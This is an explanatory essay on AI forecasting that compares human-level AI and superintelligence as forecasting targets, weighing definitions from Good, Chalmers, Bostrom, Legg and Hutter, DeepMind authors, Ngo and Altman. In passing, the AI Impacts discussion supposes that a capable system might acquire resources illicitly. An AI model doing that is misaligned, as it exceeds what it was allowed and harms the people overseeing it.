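# Human-level AI and superintelligence as targets for forecasting and planning

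## The claim, and what makes a forecasting target well defined

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach certain abilities or have certain effects on the world. Such an estimate is called an "AI timeline". Forecasters must first choose which event to forecast, and that choice can matter as much as any reasoning about the pace of progress. For example, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on 31 October 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put even odds on "weak" artificial general intelligence by 2028 and on the "strong" kind by 2040.

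Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people need intelligence to do. Human-level AI can do roughly everything a person can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at about human level, and most writers use the term almost interchangeably with human-level AI. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI-testing organisation METR, gives the common definition of AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and notes that definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in virtually all domains.

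According to a long-held view, human-level AI is more clearly defined than superintelligence, especially when it means human-level performance on specified tasks, and is therefore easier to discuss, forecast and plan around. This would make it the better target, meaning the event or level of ability that a forecast or plan is about. Whether this view is right depends partly on how a clear definition affects forecasting.

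### Resolution criteria and the clairvoyance test

To score predictions, forecasters write resolution criteria, the rules for judging later whether the predicted event happened. Metaculus wants its questions specified so that everyone understands, beforehand and afterwards, which outcomes count. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, part of the documentation of the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For a robotaxi firm, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those come months apart. Asking whether Waymo will carry a paying passenger in London by a set date removes most of the ambiguity.

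The clairvoyance test, which comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is a quick way to check whether a question is well defined. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who propose forecasting questions, describes the test as giving your question to a clairvoyant and seeing whether they could look into the future and definitively tell you the answer. The question fails if they would have to ask what you meant. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that a question that passes leaves little room for debate about which forecasters were on the right side of "maybe".

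Old forecasts include both well-defined and poorly defined targets. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in decades-old predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by the year 2000. This target is well defined because there is one number to look up. A 1964 forecast about AI said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It didn't specify whether a chess computer would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else, so even a clairvoyant with a perfect view of the year 2000 could not say whether it came true.

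Even a target that passes the test needs someone to be measuring the relevant quantity when the date arrives. Muehlhauser also found precisely worded forecasts that nobody could properly check. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers he commissioned to assess it found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000 itself, so they had to guess a little.

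A forecasting question that isn't well defined can still be used if it names a judge. Tetlock described one such measure, which he credited to Drazen Prelec of MIT. Forecasters would be asked whether an expert panel on Russia would, at the end of 2016, consider the country more aggressive than the year before. The panel's consensus serves as the definition of "aggressive". Similarly, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the problem of how the panel is supposed to decide, and Muehlhauser adds that human judges can be prohibitively expensive. Still, the method is relevant to comparing human-level AI and superintelligence as targets, because a panel could rule on either.

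### Five questions to ask of a target

Clear wording is only one of the things a target needs. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from 2023, has four criteria for a good milestone, meaning a specified achievement on the way to something larger. People should be able to evaluate it without ambiguity. It should indicate real impact on the economy and society, it should relate directly to the question of interest instead of standing in for it, and it should not admit "degenerate solutions", which satisfy the letter of the milestone and miss the point. Forecasting and planning add two more needs, a link to present evidence and enough warning. Put together, they give five questions:

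- Can anyone tell when it has happened?
- Does it connect to something measurable today?
- Does it track what people care about?
- Does it come early enough to guide action?
- Could a trick meet it?

Resolution criteria address the first. The second matters because a forecaster who can't measure anything now has nothing to update on. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described its method in AXRP's podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). The group takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and repeatedly breaks it into smaller ones until some can be answered. One of these led to the history of the cotton gin. For present-day measurement, Second Thoughts considers the share of open requests for improvements on public software projects that an AI can resolve by itself. This measure is desirable in that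 it is a sliding scale tied to useful work, but AI clears the requests it can handle as it improves. The hard ones remain, so the share stays near zero however good the systems get.

Chess is the standard example of tracking the wrong milestone. In 1958 Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, and as late as 1976 I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultra-intelligent machines very close. Both remarks appear in *What is AGI?* (2013), which Muehlhauser wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s by mechanical search, and general intelligence did not follow. Second Thoughts makes the same point about the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed while it lacked the memory and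 reliable extended reasoning that legal practice requires. Chess and the bar exam were good tests of people, but they were well defined enough for a machine to succeed without the broader abilities that people bring to them.

Cruder tricks can also meet a target. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of prose from a simple program called Racter, met the target "first published book by an AI" in 1984. Second Thoughts suggests that the book probably would not have been published if a person had written it.

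Targets based on substantial economic effects tend to be met late. For example, AI displacing people in a particular job is hard to fake for long, but regulation and ordinary friction delay adoption, so displacement will often come well after AI is able to do the work. A planner who waits for it loses the time in between.

These demands conflict. Real work is a better guide to impact than an exam is, but it changes as AI takes over parts of it. Second Thoughts proposes about ten milestones and says that only two seem to meet all the demands. These are acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is doubtful because it is as tidy and self-contained as the bar exam, which leaves only the laundry task.

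### The argument in numbered premises

With those questions in hand, the case for human-level targets looks like this:

1. People exist, so human-level performance has a reference that researchers can measure.
2. Researchers can specify tasks and score performance on them.
3. Superintelligence has neither a reference nor an agreed scale.
4. A forecast is useful only if someone can tell whether it came true.
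5. The consequences that plans must cover begin at about human level.

So human-level AI is the better target. Grace, AI Impacts and Muehlhauser each work from some of this argument's five premises, but the writings discussed here don't show that any of them accepts all five.

Muehlhauser started with the first two premises. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* he answered the objection that AGI is too ill-defined to say much about with four possible tests, in what he thought was rising order of difficulty. A program could fool half its judges in a thirty-minute conversation, a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar house, a robot could take a university degree alongside human students, or machines could pass the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, by being able to do economically important jobs. Muehlhauser leaned towards the last, and suggested a fixed list of jobs with a vocational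 exam for each. He conceded that this was a bit unfair, since he doubted that any single person could pass all the exams. That matters for premise 1 because the employment test compares machines with a whole workforce, and no single worker is "human-level" by that standard.

By 2016 he had put numbers in. Muehlhauser's study of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy took up the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used in a survey for AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. His version was a machine that

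- covers 95% of the occupations the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists,
- performs at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do each job,
- needs no more than six months of training, and
- costs no more than 10,000 times as much as that person.

He then pointed out that other purposes call for other settings. Someone interested in the job market might choose 70% of occupations, a year of training and the cost of a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask for the 90th-percentile worker's performance after one month of training at any price. This is the strongest case for premise 2, because each version is specific enough to argue about. It also means that "human-level AI" refers to a family of targets, which AI may reach at very different times.

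AI Impacts relies on the same two premises. For its 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, it defined HLMI as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*Human-Level AI*, 2014, since updated). It told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. That keeps law and custom out of the question, but it makes the event harder to observe, because feasibility may not leave records as adoption does. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a more recent case, builds a quantifiable framework around comparison with a well-educated adult.

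Some AI scientists reject premise 1. Asked when human-level AI would arrive, Pat Hayes, a past president of the field's main American association, replied that he did not accept the notion as meaningful, and William Uther and Alan Bundy gave similar answers. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* quotes all three and responds that imprecise definitions can still be useful. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, agreed with the critics that the term misleads, because a machine with the full set of human skills would be far past human level at many of them, and because people confuse matching human ability at any cost with matching it at the cost of a human. So premise 1 holds in a modest form, since there are people to measure, but someone still has to choose which people and on what terms.

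These writers mostly don't address premise 3. Muehlhauser's study does not weigh human-level AI against superintelligence as a target, and AI Impacts does not argue that superintelligence is ill-defined. Others hold nearly the opposite view. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the online companion to a book on AI risk, mostly avoids "human-level" because it could reasonably mean several things, and treats superintelligence as the more important distinction. It describes smarter-than-human AI partly by comparison with the smartest individual humans, which gives it a reference point. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the threshold higher, beyond what large groups of top experts could do together. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as worded, because superintelligence has reference points based on people, just as human-level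 AI does. Defenders of the premise would have to weaken it to say that there is less agreement about these reference points, or that nobody knows how to measure the distance above them, and both are claims about degree.

Support for premise 4 comes from people who study forecasting in general. In another session of *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) complained that pundits give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Muehlhauser found the same fault throughout the historical record, but he did not go as far as "useful only if". He allowed that one can judge a vague forecast when every reasonable reading of it comes out the same way, and that a forecaster may sensibly make one just to indicate what they expect. A government might be right to act on a vague but well-founded warning, but it could not learn much afterwards about how good its forecasters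 were.

AI Impacts partly supports premise 5. It holds that human-level AI at human cost is the relevant concept for machines replacing workers, very fast economic growth, and AI development that feeds on itself. Human-level AI at any cost matters for how people will react and for whether such a system might acquire resources illicitly. On the same page, AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may apply before any system technically qualifies. A machine could lack a few human skills and still upend a labour market. Premise 5 therefore depends heavily on the word "about". If the important consequences start well below human level, human-level AI fails the question about timing.

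### Three senses of "better target"

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because a "better" target could be one that is easier to define, easier to predict, or more useful for decisions. A target can have any one of these advantages without the others.

A well-defined question can still be hard to predict. Which party will hold a legislature's majority two elections from now is about as well defined as a question gets, but Muehlhauser thinks probably nobody can beat chance on it. Similarly, he specified HLMI with four numerical conditions, but his 70% confidence interval still ran from roughly 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. Other predictions are easy but not useful, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

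The argument is incomplete, because none of its five premises is a reason to think human-level AI is easier to predict than superintelligence. The first four are about defining and scoring, and the fifth is about usefulness. Muehlhauser thought capabilities were probably easier to forecast than the particular technical solutions behind them, but superintelligence is a capability too. A better reason is that human-level AI should come no later than superintelligence, and nearer events are usually easier to predict. In Tetlock's early studies of expert judgement, accuracy fell towards chance at around five years out, although Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had assumed. This reason depends on how near the target is, so it would favour a near target even if a more distant one were better defined.

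Tetlock sees a trade-off between how well defined a question is and how useful it is, which he calls rigour against relevance. Policymakers care whether the eurozone is stable, but forecasting tournaments can ask only about things like Spanish bond yields, which are a rather weak indicator of that stability. He suggests asking clusters of small questions, each of which shifts the larger debate somewhat. Forecasters can take the same approach to AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three forecasters with strong track records, and drew from the interviews 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views about AI risk. They then estimated each question's "value of information" for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A question with excellent resolution criteria could still have a value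 near zero.

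## What definitions of superintelligence settle and leave open

According to Premise 3, superintelligence has neither a reference nor an agreed scale. A reference is something to compare a machine with, such as the best living mathematician, and a scale is a way to state how far apart the two are. A definition can supply one without the other. If two well-informed people agree about everything an AI system does but still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence, the definition has left open whatever they disagree about.

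### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". I. J. Good used this definition to argue that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. He thought people would not need to invent anything else, as long as the first machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

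Good's definition has a clear reference, the cleverest person at each activity, but "far" and "all" are unclear. Read literally, "all" makes an ultraintelligent machine impossible, because a careful child can always force a draw at noughts and crosses and no machine can far surpass that. The definition therefore needs exceptions, and our two observers may allow different ones. For example, only one of them might accept a machine that outdoes every scientist and engineer but writes mediocre comedy. They could also disagree about whether a machine "far" surpasses the best mathematician if that mathematician still beats it one time in five. Good's own argument doesn't depend on either question, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

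The philosopher David Chalmers gave "far" a size. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three labels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The comparison with a mouse makes AI++ easier to imagine, but nobody has measured the distance from mouse to human on a scale that continues upwards, so people could interpret it very differently. One person might note that a human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and conclude that AI++ needs perhaps a thousand times the computing power of a human brain. Another might think of what mice can't do at all, such as algebra, and expect AI++ to understand whole subjects that humans can't. People might struggle to recognise a system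 that met this second requirement.

Where AI++ begins also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the cleverest person scores 100. The gap is 99, so AI++ begins at 199. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the mouse scores 0 and the person scores 2, so AI++ begins at 4, which is 10,000 on the original scale. Chalmers assumed for the sake of argument that a single measure assigns a value to every system, but he acknowledged that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allowed only measures that fit our ordinary sense of intelligence well enough. That is reasonable for a philosophical argument, but a forecaster can't use it to decide whether AI++ begins at 199 or 10,000.

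Chalmers also proposed replacing "intelligence" with more specific capacities. The first is one that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can build better programmers. The second is one that people care about and that rises along with the first, such as some kind of reasoning. If the first explodes, so does the second. This approach is more promising for forecasting because these capacities could be tested. But it replaces one target with several, and Chalmers points out that which capacities rise together is an open question. A measure of intelligence might track calculation well and wisdom badly, and a correlation that holds among people might not hold among machines.

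The philosopher Nick Bostrom changed his wording over the years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) described one that "vastly outperforms" the best human brains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* asked for an intellect whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This last version doesn't mention the best brains, so a reader has to decide whether "humans" means typical people, the most gifted, or all of us together. "Virtually all" and "of interest" allow for exceptions such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, but they also let each observer choose the exceptions. If a system is far ahead of every physicist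 but negotiates about as well as a competent diplomat, two observers could both cite Bostrom's definition and disagree about whether the system is superintelligent.

The book also divides superintelligence into three forms, some much easier to measure than others. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, repeats Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain. If it ran ten thousand times faster than a biological brain, it could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Premise 3 is wrong about this form, because we can time a system and compare its speed with a person's. The observers would instead disagree about whether the system can do "everything" a human mind can. Language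 models already process a book in seconds, but that alone doesn't make them speed superintelligences.

Bostrom would count a simulation of an average person running at a million times normal speed as a superintelligence. Chalmers would not count it even as AI+, because he stipulated that extra speed alone is not extra intelligence.

A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller intellects. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives Bostrom's condition that the collective's performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The comparison is with existing organisations, and the word "current" makes the threshold depend on the year. A company in 2026 with AI tools can do things that no company could do in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of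 Bostrom's chapter, such a collective is especially good at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, and it improves with more intellects or better organisation. This suggests measuring a collective superintelligence by the size of the human organisation that would match it, as later definitions do.

EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the remaining form, quality, as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Premise 3 looks right for this form, because "qualitatively much more" has no unit. The best evidence would be answers that are hard to find and easy to check, such as a proof or a working machine. Where checking is as hard as finding, as with a 50-year plan for a country, the observers may have no way to tell whether a system qualifies.

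### A scale without people on it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that doesn't refer to people at all. It scores an agent, meaning anything that observes, acts and receives rewards, by how well it does on average over every task that a computer could in principle set. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.
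- π is the agent, written as a rule that picks its next action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ is one environment, a small world with a task in it, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with total reward in each limited to between 0 and 1.
- Σ means that the terms for all these environments are added together.
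- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum.

An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits gets about a millionth. Simple environments therefore count much more than complex ones. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score falls between 0 and 1.

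Any gain in any environment raises the score slightly, so agents lie on a continuum, and human level is not a special point on it. At the upper end is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier. AIXI treats every computable world as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, updates these probabilities from observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. By construction, no agent can score higher. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, uses this endpoint to argue that machine intelligence beyond the human level is at least a coherent idea.

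However, forecasters can't use the measure to predict a date, because nobody can compute it. To find K(μ), you must be sure that no shorter program simulates the same environment. Some shorter candidates may run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will. AIXI is incomputable too. Programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues call them impractical. The question "Will an AI score above 0.9 by 2035?" is therefore precise but useless to a forecaster, whereas Muehlhauser's researchers could at least guess about cities with a million inhabitants.

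The scores also depend on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. One machine can simulate another by running an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for many purposes, but it matters here because the formula has K in an exponent. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, switching machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

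Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable agent, however unintelligent, one can choose a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A version of AIXI built around one machine can also score near the minimum when the weights come from a different machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Genewein and colleagues say only that the choice of machine may be a problem in practice as well as in theory.

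Other critics object to the idea of a neutral measure. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that "intelligence", like "health", carries a judgement about which abilities are desirable, and they cite universal intelligence as a definition that hides this judgement. The formula does contain one, because someone decided that short programs should count for more. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the formula to tasks that people care about, which would make the judgement explicit, but they warn that a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

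The definitions of superintelligence from Good to Bostrom compare machines with people, but most don't include a scale for measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter provide a scale, but no one can say where a person would fall on it.

### Ten thousand experts in 2010

Genewein and colleagues base their working definitions on comparisons with people rather than using the Legg-Hutter score literally. AGI performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which rules out systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman at one board game. The comparison is with the best that a well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its most gifted member or a team of the ideal size. Otherwise, a system could meet the standard for writing novels by outperforming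 ten thousand people working together, who would probably do worse than one good novelist.

In the paper's more concrete version of the definition, an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural resources of 2010. It should also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that would mean outperforming 200,000 person-years of work in a year or less. The paper compares these groups to whole specialised research fields or large corporations.

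The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. If the experts could use whatever technology exists at the time, the standard would rise with every advance in AI. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the problem. They could not do that in ten years with 2010 technology. Chalmers had similarly fixed his human baseline at current standards, so that people with brain implants would not change it.

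Fixing the technology at its 2010 level keeps the standard constant, but it also makes the comparison hypothetical, because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and have them forget everything their fields have learned since then. It is also unclear which of their own inventions the experts may use. If they build a better microscope in year three, observers might disagree about whether it counts as 2010 technology when the experts use it in year four.

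Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI by "human obsolescence", the point at which a system performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They rejected this definition for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people may still improve on what AI does alone even when it is well into the superintelligent range. It also encourages the mistaken belief that people no longer matter, when someone still has to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

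Neither reason has to do with testing, and the rejected definition is easier to test. An experimenter could give one copy of the system a set of problems, give another copy the same problems plus a team of living experts with their usual tools, and compare the results. Nobody would have to imagine the year 2010, though the test would be expensive and would take many problems to establish "virtually".

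Genewein and colleagues don't give a sharp threshold, and they explain why they don't need one. Intelligence is a continuum on the Legg-Hutter view, and they study how AI might move along it, through larger models, new methods, groups of cooperating AIs or AI that improves itself. For this they need ASI to be well above AGI, but they don't need to know exactly where either begins. That is reasonable in a paper about routes to ASI, but it doesn't apply to forecasting, because a forecaster who gives a date has to say what will happen on that date.

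They also acknowledge a large area in between. They say a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks, but doesn't exceed them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, below the one they define. *Keep the Future Human* uses "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, and keeps "superintelligence" for something beyond that. Two observers using different definitions could therefore give the same system different names while agreeing on everything it can do.

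### Counting people and doubling gaps

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, had already suggested a more general way to use groups of people as a scale. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that outperforms most experts at the majority of cognitive tasks when the experts have a time limit of t. A one-minute AGI, for example, beats most experts who have a minute for each task. For superintelligence, he added a number of people, so a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. By superintelligence he typically means something like a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which outdoes all of humanity working together for a year.

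This describes superintelligence with two numbers, how many people a system can outperform and how long they have to work. Genewein and colleagues' definition corresponds to about tens of thousands of people working for ten years, and Ngo's to eight billion people working for one. Ngo's version involves vastly more labour, eight billion person-years against a few hundred thousand, but it isn't necessarily harder to beat. Eight billion people can get through a lot of a problem in a year if it splits into independent parts. But when each step depends on the last, most of them have nothing to do, and the smaller group will get further because it has ten years. The two numbers therefore don't give a single ranking, and which system is "more superintelligent" depends on the kind of problem.

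The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses differences between individual humans instead. It calls an AI superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional. This is a better measure than the comparison with a mouse, because a median professional and a top one can take the same test.

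Chess shows how the definition works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the median professional has a rating of 2,500 and the best player 2,850. The gap is 350 points, so a superintelligent player needs a rating twice that far above the best player's, or 3,550. But chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Measured in odds, with the median professional at 1, the best player is at about 7.5. The gap is then 6.5, and adding twice that to 7.5 gives a threshold of 20.5, which converts back to a rating of about 3,025. Switching from ratings to odds has lowered the threshold by more than 500 points. Chalmers's rescaling problem thus recurs even in chess, which has an unusually good scale, and most professions have no scale at all.

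### One cure, three verdicts

To compare these three definitions, suppose that an AI system is asked to find a cure for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder caused by a fault in a single gene, and that doctors have a proven cure three years later.

Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, we have to ask what tens of thousands of coordinated experts would have achieved between 2010 and 2020. Researchers had known the gene for Huntington's since 1993 and did not find a cure in that decade, but the real field was smaller and less coordinated than the imaginary one. The imaginary experts would also have started without CRISPR gene editing, which arrived in 2012, though they might have invented it. The definition also requires a tenfold speed-up. Huntington's develops slowly, so a trial that proves a cure could easily take more than a year, and Genewein and colleagues list experiments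 that have to run in real time among the limits on any superintelligence. The system might have designed the treatment in an afternoon and still have missed the tenfold speed-up because of the trial. The two observers therefore disagree about whether the system passes, because one counts only the time to design the treatment and the other includes the trial.

Ngo's version is easier to satisfy. All of humanity would be unlikely to cure Huntington's within a year, partly because of those same trials. Ngo ignores how long the AI runs and how many copies of it there are, so on this task the system beats (one year, eight billion) even though it took three years. That seems too generous, because one year was too short for anyone to succeed and the AI had three.

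Under the gap definition, whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on who chooses the score. The definition breaks down if the score is "cured or not cured". Neither the median specialist nor the best has cured anyone of Huntington's, so the gap between them is zero, twice the gap is also zero, and any improvement would count as superintelligent. A graded score works better. If the median specialist's treatment delays symptoms by one year and the best specialist's by two, the threshold is a delay of four years, which a cure would far exceed.

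All three definitions also require success across most or virtually all tasks, so finding a single cure could never be enough to show that a system is superintelligent. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence that it isn't, because "virtually all" allows some failures and none of the definitions specifies how many.

### Altman's reversal

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has taken nearly the opposite position to premise 3. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people define it differently. That December, on the *Big Technology Podcast*, he again complained that AGI was underdefined and suggested defining superintelligence as a system that can do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company, or head of a very large scientific laboratory.

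This definition is in some ways clearer than the ones above. It names jobs, and it replaces "far" with "better than any person", so nobody has to measure how much better the AI is. It also lets the person use AI, which puts it close to the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected. Altman compared the situation to chess, where for a while a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but eventually the person's input only made the play worse.

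Altman's definition of superintelligence is concrete mostly in the sense that we can picture an AI doing the jobs he names. A country has only one president at a time, so we couldn't compare an AI president with a human one in the same period, and voters disagree about what a good president does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement more generally, listing "superintelligence" and "human-level AI" among terms whose meaning people dispute because they want different things from AI. It would be easier to judge how well an AI runs a company, since owners could compare profits over several years, but they would have to let it run real firms. Altman's remarks show that superintelligence can be defined by named jobs, as Muehlhauser did for human-level AI, but not that it is the better-defined term.

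*If Anyone Builds It* also doesn't quantify how far a superintelligence would surpass people. It assumes that individuals and real-world groups are "completely unable to compete" with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. A run of one-sided contests would be good evidence of that, but it may come too late for planners, because in some of the most important domains even one loss would be disastrous.

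### What is left of premise 3

Premise 3 was already too strong about the reference, and these definitions also weaken its claim about scale. Several of them base a scale on people, either by counting people and years or by measuring the gap between an ordinary professional and an exceptional one, but they disagree on which scale to use. A forecaster may not need a very exact threshold. Chalmers thought AI might go from AI+ to AI++ within decades, or even years. If it is unclear for two years whether a system counts as superintelligent, and the forecast is uncertain by thirty, disagreement about the definition adds little to the error, but it could dominate the error if that period lasts for decades.

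A test of superintelligence would need a list of tasks, a way to score performance on each one above the level of the best people, an actual group of people to compare against, and a number in place of "virtually all". None of these definitions includes all four. Muehlhauser put numbers on human-level AI, and someone could do the same for superintelligence, for instance by requiring better results than a hundred of the best people in each of 95% of occupations. That definition would be about as precise as his, but running the test would mean hiring those hundred people for every occupation on the list.

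## What "human level" means: which people, which tasks, at what cost

Premise 1 was that researchers can measure the reference for human-level performance, because people exist. That makes human-level AI the better-defined target only if "human level" means roughly one level of ability, and people vary a great deal. AI Impacts keeps a page of questions that need answers before "human-level AI" has a definite meaning: which human abilities count, how closely a machine has to match them, what it may cost, and whether anyone needs to have built it. The page includes little about whose abilities to use.

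### Whose abilities

The choice of reference group matters most for skills that few people have. The median adult can't read a chest X-ray, so a program that reads them badly is above human level compared with the median adult but far below it compared with radiologists. The forum post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* recommended avoiding the term. One commenter had always taken it to mean the average person, and another took it to mean anywhere from the 10th to the 100th percentile at the task in question. A physics graduate among the commenters doubted their own ability to pass the test in Metaculus's question on "human/machine intelligence parity".

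*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. The rule is sensible but easy to forget, even in the paper itself, which rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", meaning at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people aren't skilled at drawing, and DALL-E 2 might have done much worse against professional illustrators.

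The rule also changes the reference from one task to the next, so no single person sets the standard, as with Nilsson's employment test.

### Which tasks, and how many

AI Impacts observes that we don't usually care whether a human-level AI looks like a person. It is commonly required to have people's economically valuable skills, though a much narrower set is enough for some purposes, such as the ability to do AI research. Restricting the list to paid work leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. Morris and colleagues add that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may show up in the economy only indirectly, for example through books that sell.

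They also leave out physical work, because robotics seems to lag behind. In their view, physical skills make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI. They do require "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Others include physical tasks. For example, one of five AGI tests proposed by Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. A forecaster who includes cooking has to account for progress in robotics as well as software, and could end up with a much later date.

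A definition of human-level AI also has to specify how many of the tasks are enough. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a few diners will always prefer a human waiter, AI can never take over the job completely, but that makes hardly any difference. Requiring all economically useful skills is therefore too strict. A definition that requires "most" or "nearly all" has to specify the fraction, and whether it refers to occupations, workers or wages.

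### How good a substitute

AI Impacts also imagines AI that replaces every hairdresser and gives haircuts that are all a little worse in some respects but very cheap. If this AI doesn't count as human-level, AI could replace everybody without ever being human-level. If it does count, we need a different criterion for human level. It isn't enough that buyers prefer what a machine produces, because many machines already meet that standard. A company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but no one would call a microscope human-level AI.

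"As good as a person" has to mean something between reproducing a person's work exactly and making a product that customers prefer. We don't need to choose a standard for exams because they come with marks, but most work, such as cutting hair, does not.

### Built, or merely possible

Definitions also differ on whether the system has to exist. AI Impacts asks whether someone must have built it and, if so, whether it must be available in a particular market, quantity or price range. Its own surveys asked only about feasibility. Morris and colleagues don't require deployment either, since law and ethics can keep a capable system off the market, but they do ask for a demonstration.

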